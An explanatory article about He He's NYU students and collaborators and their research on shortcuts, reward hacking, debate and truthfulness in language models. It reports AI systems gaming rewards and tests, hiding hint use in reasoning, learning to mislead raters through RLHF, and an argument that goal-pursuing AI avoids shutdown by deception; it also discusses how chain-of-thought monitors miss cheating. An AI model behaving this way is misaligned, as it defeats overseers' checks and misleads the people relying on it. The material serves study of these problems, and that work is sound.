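# He He's students and collaborators at NYU, and where their work has led

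## Who has worked with He He at NYU, and how is the group tied to alignment research?

He He is an associate professor of computer science and data science at New York University (NYU). She works on natural language processing (NLP), the part of computer science that deals with human language. Most of her recent research is about how large language models work, how far people can trust them, and what happens when people use them. According to the NYU Center for Data Science's *He He* page, she earned her PhD at the University of Maryland, was a postdoc at Stanford, and spent a year working on dialogue systems at Amazon Web Services before joining NYU.

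At NYU she leads the Machine Learning for Language group, or ML², jointly with five other faculty members. The group's page lists them as Sam Bowman, Kyunghyun Cho, Eunsol Choi, Tal Linzen and João Sedoc, and their posts are in data science, computer science, linguistics and the business school. Students apply to a department's degree programme, not to ML² itself, and then work with one or more of the faculty. ML² is part of CILVR, a larger machine learning lab founded by Yann LeCun and Rob Fergus.

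Many students have two advisers. Pang, for instance, wrote his dissertation under He He and Cho, and from October 2022 to July 2024 he was also an on-and-off visiting researcher at Meta, where Jason Weston mentored him, so one of his papers may list three senior researchers from two institutions. He He's group therefore has no clear boundary, and much of the work in the following sections also belongs to other groups.

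### The terms

A language model is a program trained to predict text. With enough training, it can answer questions and write prose and code. Developers usually adapt it afterwards by finetuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as ten thousand restaurant reviews, each marked favourable or unfavourable. If most of the favourable reviews happen to mention brunch, the model may learn to treat "brunch" as a sign of praise. "Brunch" is then a spurious feature, a pattern that appears alongside the right answer in the training data but does not determine it. The model will do well on similar reviews but make mistakes on out-of-distribution cases, which differ in kind from the training examples, such as angry reviews of brunch places. A robust model stays accurate on those cases.

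Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model using people's ratings of its answers instead of fixed right answers. A second model often learns to predict those ratings, and further training pushes the first model towards whatever scores highly. But a model can get a high score without doing what the designers wanted the score to measure, which researchers call reward hacking, or reward gaming in some of the group's papers. For example, a model that must write code to pass a set of tests might rewrite the tests.

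A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. Nitish Joshi and co-authors proposed the "truthful persona" hypothesis, which is that truthful sources share features, and that a model learns to represent those features and can imitate them.

### The people

The last column of the table gives the date when each position was current. A dash means that no later position has been confirmed.

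| Person | Role at NYU or with He He | Advisers | Later position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitish Joshi | PhD student from August 2020 | He He | — |
| Richard Yuanzhe Pang | PhD, 2024 | He He, Kyunghyun Cho | Research scientist, Meta (2025) |
| Vishakh Padmakumar | PhD student from about 2020, since graduated | He He | Stanford University (by 2026) |
| Abulhair Saparov | Postdoc until 2024 | He He | Assistant professor, Purdue University (2025) |
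| Jane Pan | PhD student | He He, Sam Bowman | — |
| Shi Feng | Postdoc until 2024 | Sam Bowman, He He | Assistant professor, George Washington University (February 2026) |
| Yanda Chen | PhD, 2024 | He He, Kathleen McKeown, Zhou Yu | Technical staff, Anthropic (2025) |
| Chen Zhao | Postdoc until 2023 | He He, Kyunghyun Cho | Assistant professor, NYU Shanghai (2025) |
| Trieu Trinh | PhD, 2024 | He He | Research scientist, Google DeepMind (2025) |
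| Jacob Pfau | PhD student from autumn 2022 | Sam Bowman, He He | Founding team, Resolution (June 2026) |
| Javier Rando | Visiting student, 2023 | He He | PhD student, ETH Zurich (2025) |
| Hannah Rose Kirk | Visiting student from Oxford, 2023 | He He | — |

Not all of these people went on to work on safety. Pang works on post-training for Meta's Llama models. According to Purdue University's *14 New Faculty Members Join Purdue Computer Science* (2024), Saparov wants models to generalise beyond their training data, partly with symbolic methods. Padmakumar has continued to publish with He He and Pan, most recently on what makes a model's writing novel.

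At least three people who have worked with He He at NYU have made careers in alignment, which aims to get AI systems to pursue the goals their operators intend. Chen led a 2025 study at Anthropic, summarised in the news report *Reasoning for No Reason*. The researchers added hints towards wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. The hints influenced the models' answers, but the models often left them out of their chains of thought.

 

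Feng runs a lab on oversight and deception at George Washington University. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) awarded the lab $820,000 for a two-year project on when and how models learn to mislead their supervisors, with another $680,000 for Kianté Brantley at Harvard. In George Washington University's *New Research Aims to Curb Deception in AI Systems* (2026), Feng says the project grew out of earlier findings that RLHF can teach models to give wrong answers that look right.

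Pfau worked as a research scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute while still an NYU student, according to MATS's *Jacob Pfau* page. In June 2026 he joined the founding team of Resolution, a nonprofit originally named Sequent. Its founders think testing alone will not provide good grounds for confidence before a superintelligent system exists, and they want to add theory, including proofs that a training method becomes safe under stated assumptions.

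### How the Alignment Research Group began

Pfau and Feng both came through the NYU Alignment Research Group (ARG), which Bowman started in 2022. Before the launch, Bowman described in a hiring call, *NYU is hiring alignment-interested researchers!*, a planned centre for experiments on large language models. Open Philanthropy was paying for the first project, on debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. The hope is that the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood.

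Bowman explained his reasons in a launch post on NYU's website. He argued that progress had been fast and largely accidental. Nobody had designed GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to reason in written steps, yet it turned out to be well suited to doing so. He thought another decade at the same pace could plausibly bring human-like behaviour in most language use, reasoning and planning. Even a clumsy system of that kind, he warned, would let a government assign the equivalent of one censor to every citizen, and its owners could gather wealth and power on a destabilising scale.

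In the more contested part of the post, Bowman discusses systems that pursue goals of their own. Almost any goal, pursued hard enough, gives a system reason to avoid being switched off and to acquire resources, by deception if necessary. Bowman granted that a system would need a clear understanding of its own situation and operators to behave this way, which the models of 2022 did not have. This only partly reassured him, because it also made the danger hard to study in advance. He gave the example of a model finetuned with RLHF to be truthful. An ordinary model would probably learn to try to tell the truth, but a sufficiently aware one might learn to say whatever its developers believe, true or not, and the two would look alike in training.

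Some of the planned projects would therefore test debate and related ways of using an unreliable AI system to help people oversee it. Others would use "sandwiching", in which researchers must solve a task reliably with the help of an untrustworthy model that has knowledge they lack. Bowman also wanted to know whether a model finetuned to be truthful on easy questions stays truthful on hard ones, and how much a model's stated reasoning can differ from what it actually does. Joshi's work on truthfulness and the group's work on reasoning are closely related to those last two questions.

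About a dozen researchers joined ARG at the start. Bowman added that "not everyone here will endorse everything I said above", so membership is poor evidence of what any member, including He He, thinks about catastrophe.

Bowman started ARG, but He He evidently supervised researchers there from early on. NYU Center for Data Science's *Jacob Pfau* page, which describes his work as of 2022, places him in the group under both Bowman and He He. A 2024 talk notice from George Mason University also describes Feng's postdoc in ARG as being with both of them.

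### ARG after Bowman

Bowman was already stepping away from NYU when ARG opened. His research leave began in summer 2022, and he spent most of it leading a team at Anthropic. He continued to advise research at NYU but took no new students. On a later version of his homepage, he calls the leave long-term and dates his leadership of ARG to 2022–24.

The group continued after that. In July 2026 NYU (2026) announced that ARG had joined the External Red Team Alliance, a Microsoft programme that supports outside safety testing, and named Bowman, He He and Mengye Ren, another NYU computer scientist, as its leaders. This seems to conflict with the dates Bowman himself gives. The announcement also calls He He an assistant professor, which is out of date, so its wording may come from an older description. He He and Ren probably now run the group at NYU, with Bowman still listed as a leader.

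Membership came with an unrestricted gift of $25,000, less than a third of the minimum salary of $90,000 a year that the NYU Alignment Research Group (ARG) advertised for a postdoc in 2023. The advertisement, *Postdoc/Research Scientist Position in Language Model Alignment*, also listed "30+ high-end GPUs on a good day", the specialised chips on which researchers train models. A group with those means cannot build frontier models, but it can design careful experiments and collect good data. Two of the best-known products of this circle are sets of questions.

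### Shared work: two question sets and a survey

QuALITY (2022) is a multiple-choice test of reading comprehension over long texts, typically around 5,000 words or word-pieces each. Pang, Alicia Parrish and Joshi were joint first authors, and Padmakumar, He He and Bowman were among the eight other authors. The question writers read the whole passage before writing a question. To check that skimming was not enough, the team gave the questions to people who had very little time to search the text, and they could answer only about half.

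That property also made QuALITY useful for studying how a weaker judge might supervise a stronger adviser, since someone who has read the story is an expert relative to someone who has not. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that reading one round of arguments for a right and a wrong answer did not help people choose between them. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues (2023), including Padmakumar, allowed longer exchanges between human debaters who could see the story, before judges who could not. The judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Khan and colleagues (2024) then had language models debate QuALITY questions, and human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% without debate.

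These results are encouraging, but the setting favors debate because debaters can settle much of their disagreement by quoting the story. Many real questions have no such text.

GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, partly removes that crutch. Bowman was its senior author and Pang a co-author; He He was not on the paper. Specialists wrote the questions. Two other specialists in the same field tried each one, as did three skilled people from outside the field, who could search the web. The outsiders spent over 35 minutes per question on average but got only about a third right.

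NYU's *Can Good Benchmarks Contain Mistakes?*, written by one of the benchmark's creators after critics found a faulty physics question, examines how reliable the benchmark's answers are. On the full set, the experts who checked the questions agreed with the question writer 65% of the time. In a quarter of the disagreements, the expert acknowledged a mistake, which raises agreement to about 74% and means that up to 26% of the questions might be flawed. Most developers test on the "diamond" subset, where the error rate should be much lower because both experts answered each question correctly, or one did and the other made a demonstrable mistake.

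According to the post, such a test remains useful up to its ceiling. A rising score plausibly reflects better science until it reaches 74% on the full collection, after which a model may increasingly be predicting the writers' mistakes. Raising the ceiling costs money, and GPQA had already cost about $120,000, with specialists earning close to $100 an hour.

He He, Saparov and Rando all co-authored a broader piece of alignment work, the 2024 survey *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* by Usman Anwar and colleagues. The survey groups 18 open problems under the scientific understanding of models, the methods for training and deploying them, and their effects on society, and it poses more than 200 research questions. A large team with differing views wrote it, and it reports no new experiments.

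### He He as a mentor

Her current interests are narrower than the survey's scope. She mentors in MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with established researchers. She offers projects on MATS's *He He* page on reward hacking and on monitoring agents, which are models that act over many steps and leave long, complicated records. She lists three representative papers there, two on detecting or measuring reward hacking and one on how RLHF can teach models to mislead people.

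She meets each participant for 30 to 60 minutes a week and answers questions about concepts, but not code, on Slack between meetings. Participants need strong engineering skills and some familiarity with large-scale reinforcement learning. She gives the general direction in the first two weeks, participants propose the specific project, and they should have a detailed plan by the third week.

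## How did research on shortcuts in training data lead to research on reward hacking?

A model learns whatever rule gets its training examples right, and often several rules do. He He's group first studied this problem in classifiers, which sort text into categories. In 2020 Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, with He He as senior author, asked why pretrained language models such as BERT resist spurious correlations better than models trained from scratch. They found that pretrained models learn well from a few counterexamples, training cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. When counterexamples were scarce, the pretrained models did as badly as the others, so an obvious remedy is to make more counterexamples.

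### Edited sentences

Counterfactually augmented data is one way to do that. People edit a training example as little as possible to flip its correct label, and the model then trains on both versions.

Suppose a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another. The first sentence describes a woman standing beside her two children, who are eating a pizza. The second, "The two children near the lady are eating something", follows from it. If an editor changes "eating" to "drinking", the second sentence contradicts the first. The two versions differ only in that word, so every other word appears equally often with both labels. In principle, the model then can't use spurious words to predict the label.

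*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) found that edited examples helped no more than the same number of ordinary ones. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) offered an explanation. Because the edit changes only the verb, the spurious words no longer help predict the label, but neither does "two". A model trained on that pair learns to rely only on the verb, and it will miss the contradiction when another editor changes "two children" to "three children".

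They worked this out in a simplified mathematical setting. Each example has a label y, either +1 or −1, and two groups of numerical features. The robust features average yμᵣ in both training and testing. The spurious features average yμₛ in training but may be unrelated to the label at test time. A linear model fitted to the original data relies on both groups, because both predict the label in training. Suppose the training data also includes edited copies in which the robust features shift by −2yμᵣ, to the average for the opposite label, while the spurious features stay the same. The fitted model then gives the spurious features zero weight, which is ideal.

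That result assumes that the editors change every robust feature. If they change only some, the rest stay the same, as the spurious features do, and the model can't distinguish the two. Joshi and He proved that, in a toy case with all variances and overall signal strengths set to 1, incomplete editing makes the model perform worse than no editing would whenever the edited features carry less than (1+√13)/6, or about 77%, of the squared robust signal.

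Joshi and He found a similar pattern in real data. They sorted edits into types, such as inserting words, swapping a word, adding a negation or changing a number, and trained models on 700 original sentence pairs plus 700 edits of a single type. A model trained on insertions scored 79.3% on new insertions. On swapped words it scored 67.8%, compared with 75.2% for a model trained on 1,400 ordinary examples, and on negations it scored 55.0%, compared with 69.3%. Mixing more types of edit into a training set of the same size raised accuracy on a different dataset, which suggests that the problem is a lack of variety in the edits.

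The editors also introduced shortcuts. Adding "not" is an easy way to make one sentence contradict another, so negation was even more strongly correlated with contradiction in the edited data than in the original. Accuracy fell from 63.3% to 55.7% on test sentences that contained a negation but did not contradict anything.

A model can't just learn to ignore negation. In a 2022 paper, Joshi, Xiang Pan and He separated features that are irrelevant to the label, such as punctuation in a review, from features that a model needs but whose effect depends on context, such as "not".

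### Training against a learned reward

In all this work, the training examples stay fixed while the model learns. Reinforcement learning instead trains the model on outputs it writes itself. If the scoring has a flaw, the model can produce more and more outputs where the flaw appears.

In *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) extended this concern to systems that write text from an input, such as translators and summarisers. As in RLHF, developers train a reward model to predict human judgments, then train the text generator to score highly on it. Pang and colleagues identified three ways the reward model can come to give high scores to bad text, and built a Sudoku example of each.

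Sudoku is a good test bed because anyone can check the answer. The generator receives the first 36 to 80 cells of a valid grid, row by row, and must fill in the rest. The reward is a classifier's estimated probability that the finished grid is valid.

The first cause is noise in the labels. The team gave the classifier 500,000 grids marked valid and 500,000 marked invalid, but 500 of those marked valid were actually invalid. All 500 ended in 7, and no other grid in the data did. This imitates a systematic error by human raters, such as misjudging every text on some rare topic. The classifier reached 99.3% accuracy on held-out data, but when the team showed it 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7, it classified them all as valid.

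This would have been hard to detect from the test score. Only one in 2,000 examples was a grid ending in 7, so getting all of them wrong would have lowered the score by just 0.05 percentage points. The score may not have dropped at all, because the held-out data came from the same mislabelled collection and the wrong answer would have been marked correct.

When the team trained the generator, its average reward rose above 0.8, which should have meant that over 80% of its grids were valid, but fewer than 15% were. About 85% ended in 7, a pattern found in only 0.05% of the reward model's data. A generator trained only to imitate the 500,000 "valid" grids, mistakes included, produced valid grids 74.7% of the time.

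So a reward model's test accuracy is an average over a fixed set of texts, and is weak evidence of how accurately the model will score the texts a generator writes when trained against it.

The second cause doesn't require labelling mistakes. In this case, almost every invalid grid in the data happened to repeat a number in its last row. A valid grid never does, so checking the last row was nearly enough to sort the examples. The generator learned to write last rows without repeats, but 92.8% of the grids that passed this check were still invalid. Much as Joshi and He had seen with "eating" and "two", the classifier learned one real requirement but not the others.

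The third cause is a shift in the data, which Pang and colleagues call covariate shift. Every grid in the classifier's training data ended in 1, so nothing in training determined how it should score grids with other endings. It wrongly accepted 1 in 1,000 invalid grids that ended in 1, but 659 in 1,000 invalid grids with other endings.

| Flaw in the reward model's data | Reward model's test accuracy | Valid grids from the generator |
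|---|---|---|
| 0.05% of examples wrongly marked valid, all ending in 7 | 99.3% | Under 15% |
| Nearly all invalid grids repeat a number in the last row | 99.9% | About 7% (first 1,500 steps) |
| Every grid ends in 1 | 96.5% | Under 10% |

The Sudoku flaws are artificial, but the team found similar ones in real data. In a set of Chinese-to-English translations, experts had marked 98.3% of ellipses ("...") as free of error. A translation model trained on the resulting reward put ellipses in more than three quarters of its output. In another run, the model favoured the word "conduct". Where the correct translation reported evidence of Zika transmission in 66 countries, the model wrote that the countries "have been able to conduct the evidence". The team suspected that banning such words would only lead the model to subtler ones.

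A summariser showed the effect of a shift in the data. It was trained with a reward model that judged whether summaries were faithful to the source articles. The reward model's own training data had included no summaries shorter than seven tokens (words or word-pieces). After the summariser was trained, over 90% of its summaries were at most two tokens long, which left them nearly empty and therefore free of false statements.

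Pang and colleagues set out to show that reward gaming can happen, and did not measure how often it does. Their models were small, and in the Sudoku experiments they chose the settings that gave the highest reward, which probably made the gaming worse. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024) later used real conversations with Meta's chatbot BlenderBot in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*. They found that training for longer conversations could make the replies more controversial or unfriendly, while training for positive reactions could reduce such replies.

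### Remedies, and GOLD

A common defence is to penalise the generator for drifting far from a model trained by imitation. This helps, but it can also make the generator keep that model's weaknesses, and in one translation experiment repetitive output remained a problem even under a strong penalty. Another defence is to keep collecting human ratings of the generator's latest output to correct the reward model where it fails. Pang and colleagues considered this effective but expensive. It also assumes that the raters are hard to fool, which the group later had reason to doubt.

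A third option is to stop the generator from exploring. *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations* (Pang and He, 2020) had already introduced a method that does this, called GOLD. Ordinary training on human-written text penalises a model whenever it gives low probability to something a person wrote. The model therefore spreads probability over everything people might write, and some of it goes to poor text. GOLD trains on the same human-written text but weights each word by the probability the model already assigns to it, so training focuses more on what the model can do well and less on covering every possibility. Because the model never learns from its own samples, it has far less opportunity to learn to produce text for which the reward is wrong.

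GOLD raised the score for overlap with human questions from 14.2 to 16.1 on a task of writing questions about a passage. But the model became much worse at predicting held-out human text, because GOLD gives up covering the full range of what people write.

That trade-off suits programming contests, where one correct program is enough. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) reports that DeepMind used a variant of GOLD in its contest-programming system for this reason. To keep training stable, the team softened the weights by taking the square root of each probability and setting a minimum of 0.05. According to Pang, GOLD became the main learning objective in AlphaCode 2 in December 2023.

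Pang also published a correction in 2022, saying that GOLD maximises expected reward only on the training examples, not in general. This makes it harder for the model to exploit a faulty reward, but also harder for it to discover anything better than its examples.

### Reward hacking without training

In the examples so far, reward hacking came from training, which changes a model's internal parameters. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Jane Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) showed that it can also arise within a single conversation. The team had one language model act as both judge and author of an essay. The judge scored the essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, and the author rewrote it in response, for five rounds. Pan's publications page dates the preprint to 2023, but the team posted it in July 2024.

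The team started with 23 college application essays written by people and hired 23 annotators with humanities backgrounds to score every version using the same rubric as the model. Three annotators read each essay, and none saw two versions of the same essay.

With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores. By the last round, people thought the essays were getting worse, but the judge's scores stayed high. A second copy of the judge, which saw each essay without the conversation, gave scores close to the human ones. So GPT-3.5 didn't simply score every essay generously, and something about the repeated exchange inflated the scores.

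One sample essay is about a student who learned to lead a choral speaking team, and it ends with a joke about reaching the top three. The judge asked for deeper reflection. The author added stock sentences about trust and inspiring others after the joke, and the score for depth rose from 7 to 9.

The gap was clear when author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, and it widened when that number rose from one to three. When one role saw more rounds than the other, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Pan and colleagues think that the two roles share blind spots, and that a shared history leads them to misread the rubric in the same way. This explanation is plausible, and it fits their finding that the judge and the humans agreed best on grammar and punctuation, where there is less to misread. The natural test would be to pair two different models, which they did not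 do.

GPT-4 showed a milder version, and human scores for its later drafts went up. Despite an apparent conflict, this may well be compatible with a 2022 study by Alexander Pan and co-authors, which Pang and colleagues cite as evidence that more capable systems exploit flawed rewards more. In that study the reward stayed fixed as the system improved, while in the essay experiment a better author comes with a better judge.

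### Measuring effort

Reading a model's chain of thought sometimes reveals that the model is gaming its reward. But models often leave out what determined their answers, as Yanda Chen's study at Anthropic found in tests with hints.

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, proposed measuring effort instead. Exploiting a loophole is usually easier than solving the problem, so a cheating model should have its answer early, even if it keeps writing. Their method, TRACE, cuts off the chain of thought at various points, forces the model to answer, and records how often that answer earns the reward. A model that already has the leaked answer does well almost from the start, while a model that solves the problem does badly until near the end. The TRACE score is the area under the curve of reward rate against cutoff point, and the method flags a response when its score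 exceeds the average for the same model before reinforcement learning.

The team tested TRACE by planting loopholes in maths and coding tasks. In one, the correct answer appeared in the prompt disguised as a problem number. In another, the checker accepted any negative number, and models learned to reason normally and then put a minus sign on the result. The team compared TRACE with a larger model that read the chains of thought and looked for cheating. They used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed cases and false alarms. In one maths test, TRACE came close to 1.0, while the larger model levelled off near 0.7. In the matching coding test, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the larger model scored under 0.1.

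The planted loopholes were simpler than most real ones, and the method assumes that the starting model doesn't already cheat. The method also makes little sense for problems that a model can answer without reasoning. Wang and colleagues warn against using the score as a training penalty, because they expect models to learn to hide the shortcut until the end of their reasoning.

Real cases of reward hacking were already appearing by then. Wang and colleagues cite a report that Claude Sonnet 4, working on a coding benchmark, looked ahead in a project's history to find the fix it was supposed to write. They also cite a June 2025 report from METR, which evaluates frontier models, that these models were increasingly gaming their rewards in creative ways. Joshi has since moved to Google DeepMind.

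### What coding scores leave out

Two recent papers from the group study the gap between what coding benchmark scores measure and what people want them to measure. This gap makes reward hacking possible, but neither paper is about reward hacking itself, because the models in them don't exploit any loopholes.

Programmers tend to start with a vague request and add details as they go, but most benchmarks give a model a complete problem and one chance to solve it. In *When Benchmarks Talk*, Pan, Shar and colleagues (2025) cut each problem to a one-sentence summary and gave the model up to five rounds to get the missing details from a simulated user. The user was a language model with access to the full problem and a correct solution.

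They tested ten models on three sets of problems, and the rankings often differed from those in the usual one-shot test. On LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems, some models moved four places. The strongest models mostly stayed near the top, while weaker ones moved more. The LiveCodeBench sample had only 70 problems, so some of the movement may be due to chance. A simulated user who already has the solution is also more helpful than most real users. Even so, the results are a reason not to choose a coding assistant by its one-shot ranking alone.

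*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, including Pan and He He, EMNLP 2026) examines what happens after the code passes its tests. Its framework, CodeThread, takes a real software project and deletes the bodies of certain functions. An agent rewrites them, and the result must pass the same tests as the human original. The agent then attempts a further task twice, once starting from the agent-written code and once from the human code. The task and tests are the same both times, so a difference in success should come from the starting code.

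Agents did worse when building on agent-written code than on human-written code in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points, for the Chinese model GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark with longer changes to professional code. It solved 45.2% of the tasks when building on human code and 32.0% when building on agent code. Among the four combinations without a drop, the clearest gain for agent code was based on only 16 tasks.

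Standard measures of messy code, such as length and the number of branches, mostly did not predict which tasks would go wrong. Small changes in how the code checked its inputs or handled errors were better predictors. For example, an agent's function might quietly return an empty value where the human version would raise an error. Both pass the original tests, and the difference matters only when someone builds on the function. When only one of the two versions led to success, such changes multiplied the odds that it was the human version by 1.83.

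This explains only part of the gap. The team used another model to trace individual failures, and it linked about a fifth of them to these changes. Most of the rest remain unexplained. The agents ran each task once, and each chain had only two steps. Patel and colleagues expect the problems to build up over a longer series of changes, but they have not tested that, or how human programmers fare with code inherited from an agent.

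## What has the group found about truthfulness, and about what feedback-trained models do to the people who use them?

By 2023, several teams had found that they could often tell whether a statement was true from a language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it reads. This needed explaining because almost none of the text that models train on is labelled as true or false. On the safety of COVID vaccines, for instance, that text includes both the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the conspiracy site InfoWars, and a model trained on it might be expected to repeat whichever claim is most common. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023), by Joshi, Rando, Saparov, Najoung Kim of Boston University and He He, proposed an explanation.

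### The persona hypothesis

Text on the internet comes from many sources, each with its own beliefs and style, and a model predicts the next word better if it can infer what kind of source wrote the text. Recognising individual sources would not give the model a general notion of truth, since none is right about everything, but sources that are usually right may share features, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts, as the BBC and *The New York Times* do. Joshi and colleagues call these shared features a persona. A model that infers from the context which group a source belongs to can continue truthfully or untruthfully to match, even on a topic where it has never seen that source.

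In their notation, a persona λ determines which sources θ are likely, θ ~ p(θ | λ), and a source determines which text x is likely, x ~ p(x | θ). They hypothesize that a model infers λ from the text so far and writes accordingly, and that it can do so only if truthful sources share features. The hypothesis covers falsehoods that people repeat online, not ones that a model invents.

The team tested the first half on Alpaca, a small model finetuned to follow instructions, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions. They trained a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of activations, to predict whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful. The probe used only activations from the question, before Alpaca had written anything. Its best F1 score was about 65%, and it did better when given more of the question. It also beat guessing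 in five of the six largest categories, so it had not just learned which topics Alpaca is bad at.

This is modest evidence for a persona. Joshi and colleagues think the probe picks up on the question's style or a false assumption in it, so it may be detecting trick questions rather than truthful sources.

Next they finetuned Alpaca on 80% of the questions, paired with true answers, and tested it on the rest. Truthfulness on the new questions rose from 39% to 74%, even though learning that blood type has no influence on personality, for example, should not help a model see that one day's weather is weak evidence about the climate. Finetuning on false answers lowered truthfulness to 10%. A quarter as much training data worked about as well, and truthfulness also rose in whole categories that the team had left out of training. Finetuning on ordinary trivia questions made Alpaca less truthful,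 so the gain did not come from practice at answering questions.

| Finetuning data | TruthfulQA, automatic grader | TruthfulQA, human graders | BigBench misconceptions, human graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% ± 7.4 | 31.7% ± 7.1 | 54.2% ± 10.7 |
| True answers | 74.4% ± 6.6 | 58.0% ± 7.5 | 59.4% ± 10.5 |
| False answers | 9.8% ± 4.5 | 6.7% ± 3.8 | 30.7% ± 9.9 |
| Trivia | 24.4% ± 6.5 | 15.2% ± 5.4 | 45.3% ± 10.7 |

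The last column is the hardest test, because its 83 questions come from a different collection. The gain from true answers there is about four questions, well within the margin of error, while the drop from false answers is much larger and clearly outside it. So the experiment is better evidence that a model can become generally untruthful than that it can become generally truthful.

TruthfulQA also has patterns that a model can exploit. Joshi and colleagues point out in a footnote that many of its questions contain a false assumption and that "no" is often the right answer. A model could raise its score a lot just by learning to disagree, much as Joshi's earlier classifiers learned to associate "not" with contradiction.

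Others later found more such patterns. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* updated the benchmark in response, offering two answers of similar length and format for each question. *Judging by the cover*, an audit, still had to drop 314 of the 790 answer pairs before surface cues became nearly useless. Alpaca wrote its own answers instead of choosing from a list, so these scores do not apply to it directly. But it was trained on true answers from the same benchmark and could have learned how they tend to sound.

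### Arithmetic with liars

To test the second half of the hypothesis, the team needed training data in which they could control whether truthful sources had anything in common. They invented sources that write equations with made-up operators, and gave each operator a true meaning and a false one. For example, if the true meaning of op is addition, op(3,2) is 5, and if its false meaning is subtraction, the false answer is 1.

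In one version of the data, some sources used the true reading at least 80% of the time for every operator, and others at most 20%, so the truthful sources formed a cluster. In the other version, each source was right about some operators and wrong about others, with little overlap. The team trained small models from scratch on each version, then asked them what a source would answer for an operator that source had never used in the training data.

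With a cluster, the models gave true answers on the new operator for truthful sources and false answers for untruthful ones. Without a cluster, there was no clear pattern. The models even gave false answers for the most truthful source, because the most similar source in training had been wrong about that operator.

Probes could recover both the true and the false answer from a model's activations, whichever source it was imitating. The model seems to compute both and then output one. That would help explain why a little finetuning changes so much, since it only has to change which answer the model outputs.

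The experiment shows that the mechanism can work, but not that real text has the clusters it needs. Each equation had a tag naming its source, which a real model would have to infer, and the truthful sources agreed on nearly everything.

### What later persona research added

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), including ML² co-lead Tal Linzen, cited the persona paper and reduced its hypothesis to something easier to measure: true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. They looked for evidence in a collection of news articles, where about 2% of events were labeled "certain-false". Two events from the same article were both labeled false about twice as often as chance would predict. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the labels record whether an article presents an event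 as having happened, so a "false" event may be an accurate report that something did not happen.

They also trained a toy model on examples that each contained two facts, which were both correct with probability ρ and otherwise both random. A model that can tell from the first fact whether the example is correct or random can predict the second fact better. As the number of possible answers grows, the average reduction in loss per prediction approaches H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1−ρ) log₂(1−ρ) bits, which is largest when half the examples are true. The model first memorised the facts and only later learned to separate true from false. Because the data had no writing style to imitate, this suggests that a model can represent truth without representing style.

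OpenAI provided the strongest evidence that something like a persona controls behaviour. Earlier research had found that finetuning GPT-4o on insecure code made it malicious in unrelated conversations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) produced the same effect by finetuning on bad advice about health, car maintenance and other subjects. Comparing the model's activations before and after finetuning revealed a "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and suppressing it made the finetuned models behave better. This showed that the feature affects behaviour, whereas Alpaca's probe could only show a correlation. The paper describes Joshi's hypothesis as in line with its findings, and highlights the result that training on some facts improved truthfulness on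 others. But the feature it found represents a nasty character, which differs from an untruthful source.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) also cite that result in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*. They studied how far unsafe advice and flattery spread beyond the training topic in five models, but did not test truthfulness. The rate of a behaviour on the training topic, p₁, approximately predicts its rate on another topic, p₂: Φ⁻¹(p₂) ≈ α + βΦ⁻¹(p₁), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and α and β depend on the pair of topics. Much the same line fitted different models, although predictions for a model left out of the fit were far better for flattery than for unsafe advice. Training only the last few layers reduced the spread of unsafe advice but not of flattery.

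Anthropic's *Persona selection model* proposes more broadly that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and later training refines one of them, the Assistant. Anthropic is confident that this explains an important part of how assistants behave, but less sure that it explains all of it or will hold as later training gets longer. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) argues that harmful finetuning also damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct, which a simple switch of persona would not do.

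*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found that training a model to play a character barely changed what its activations represented as true, whereas emergent misalignment changed this broadly. The first result fits Joshi's picture of a model that has both a true and a false answer and picks one. The second suggests that some finetuning also changes what the model represents as true.

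### Do models learn to mislead their raters?

RLHF creates a different problem because it rewards what raters approve of, and raters make mistakes. In the essay experiment, a model judge was fooled but people were not. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training can produce answers that fool people too. Bowman, He He and Feng were the last three authors.

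The team compared models of about seven billion parameters before and after RLHF on two tasks. The first used QuALITY, the reading test with long passages. A model chose between two answers and argued for its choice, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge the answer with the passage in front of them. In the second, a model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could run the program on their own tests.

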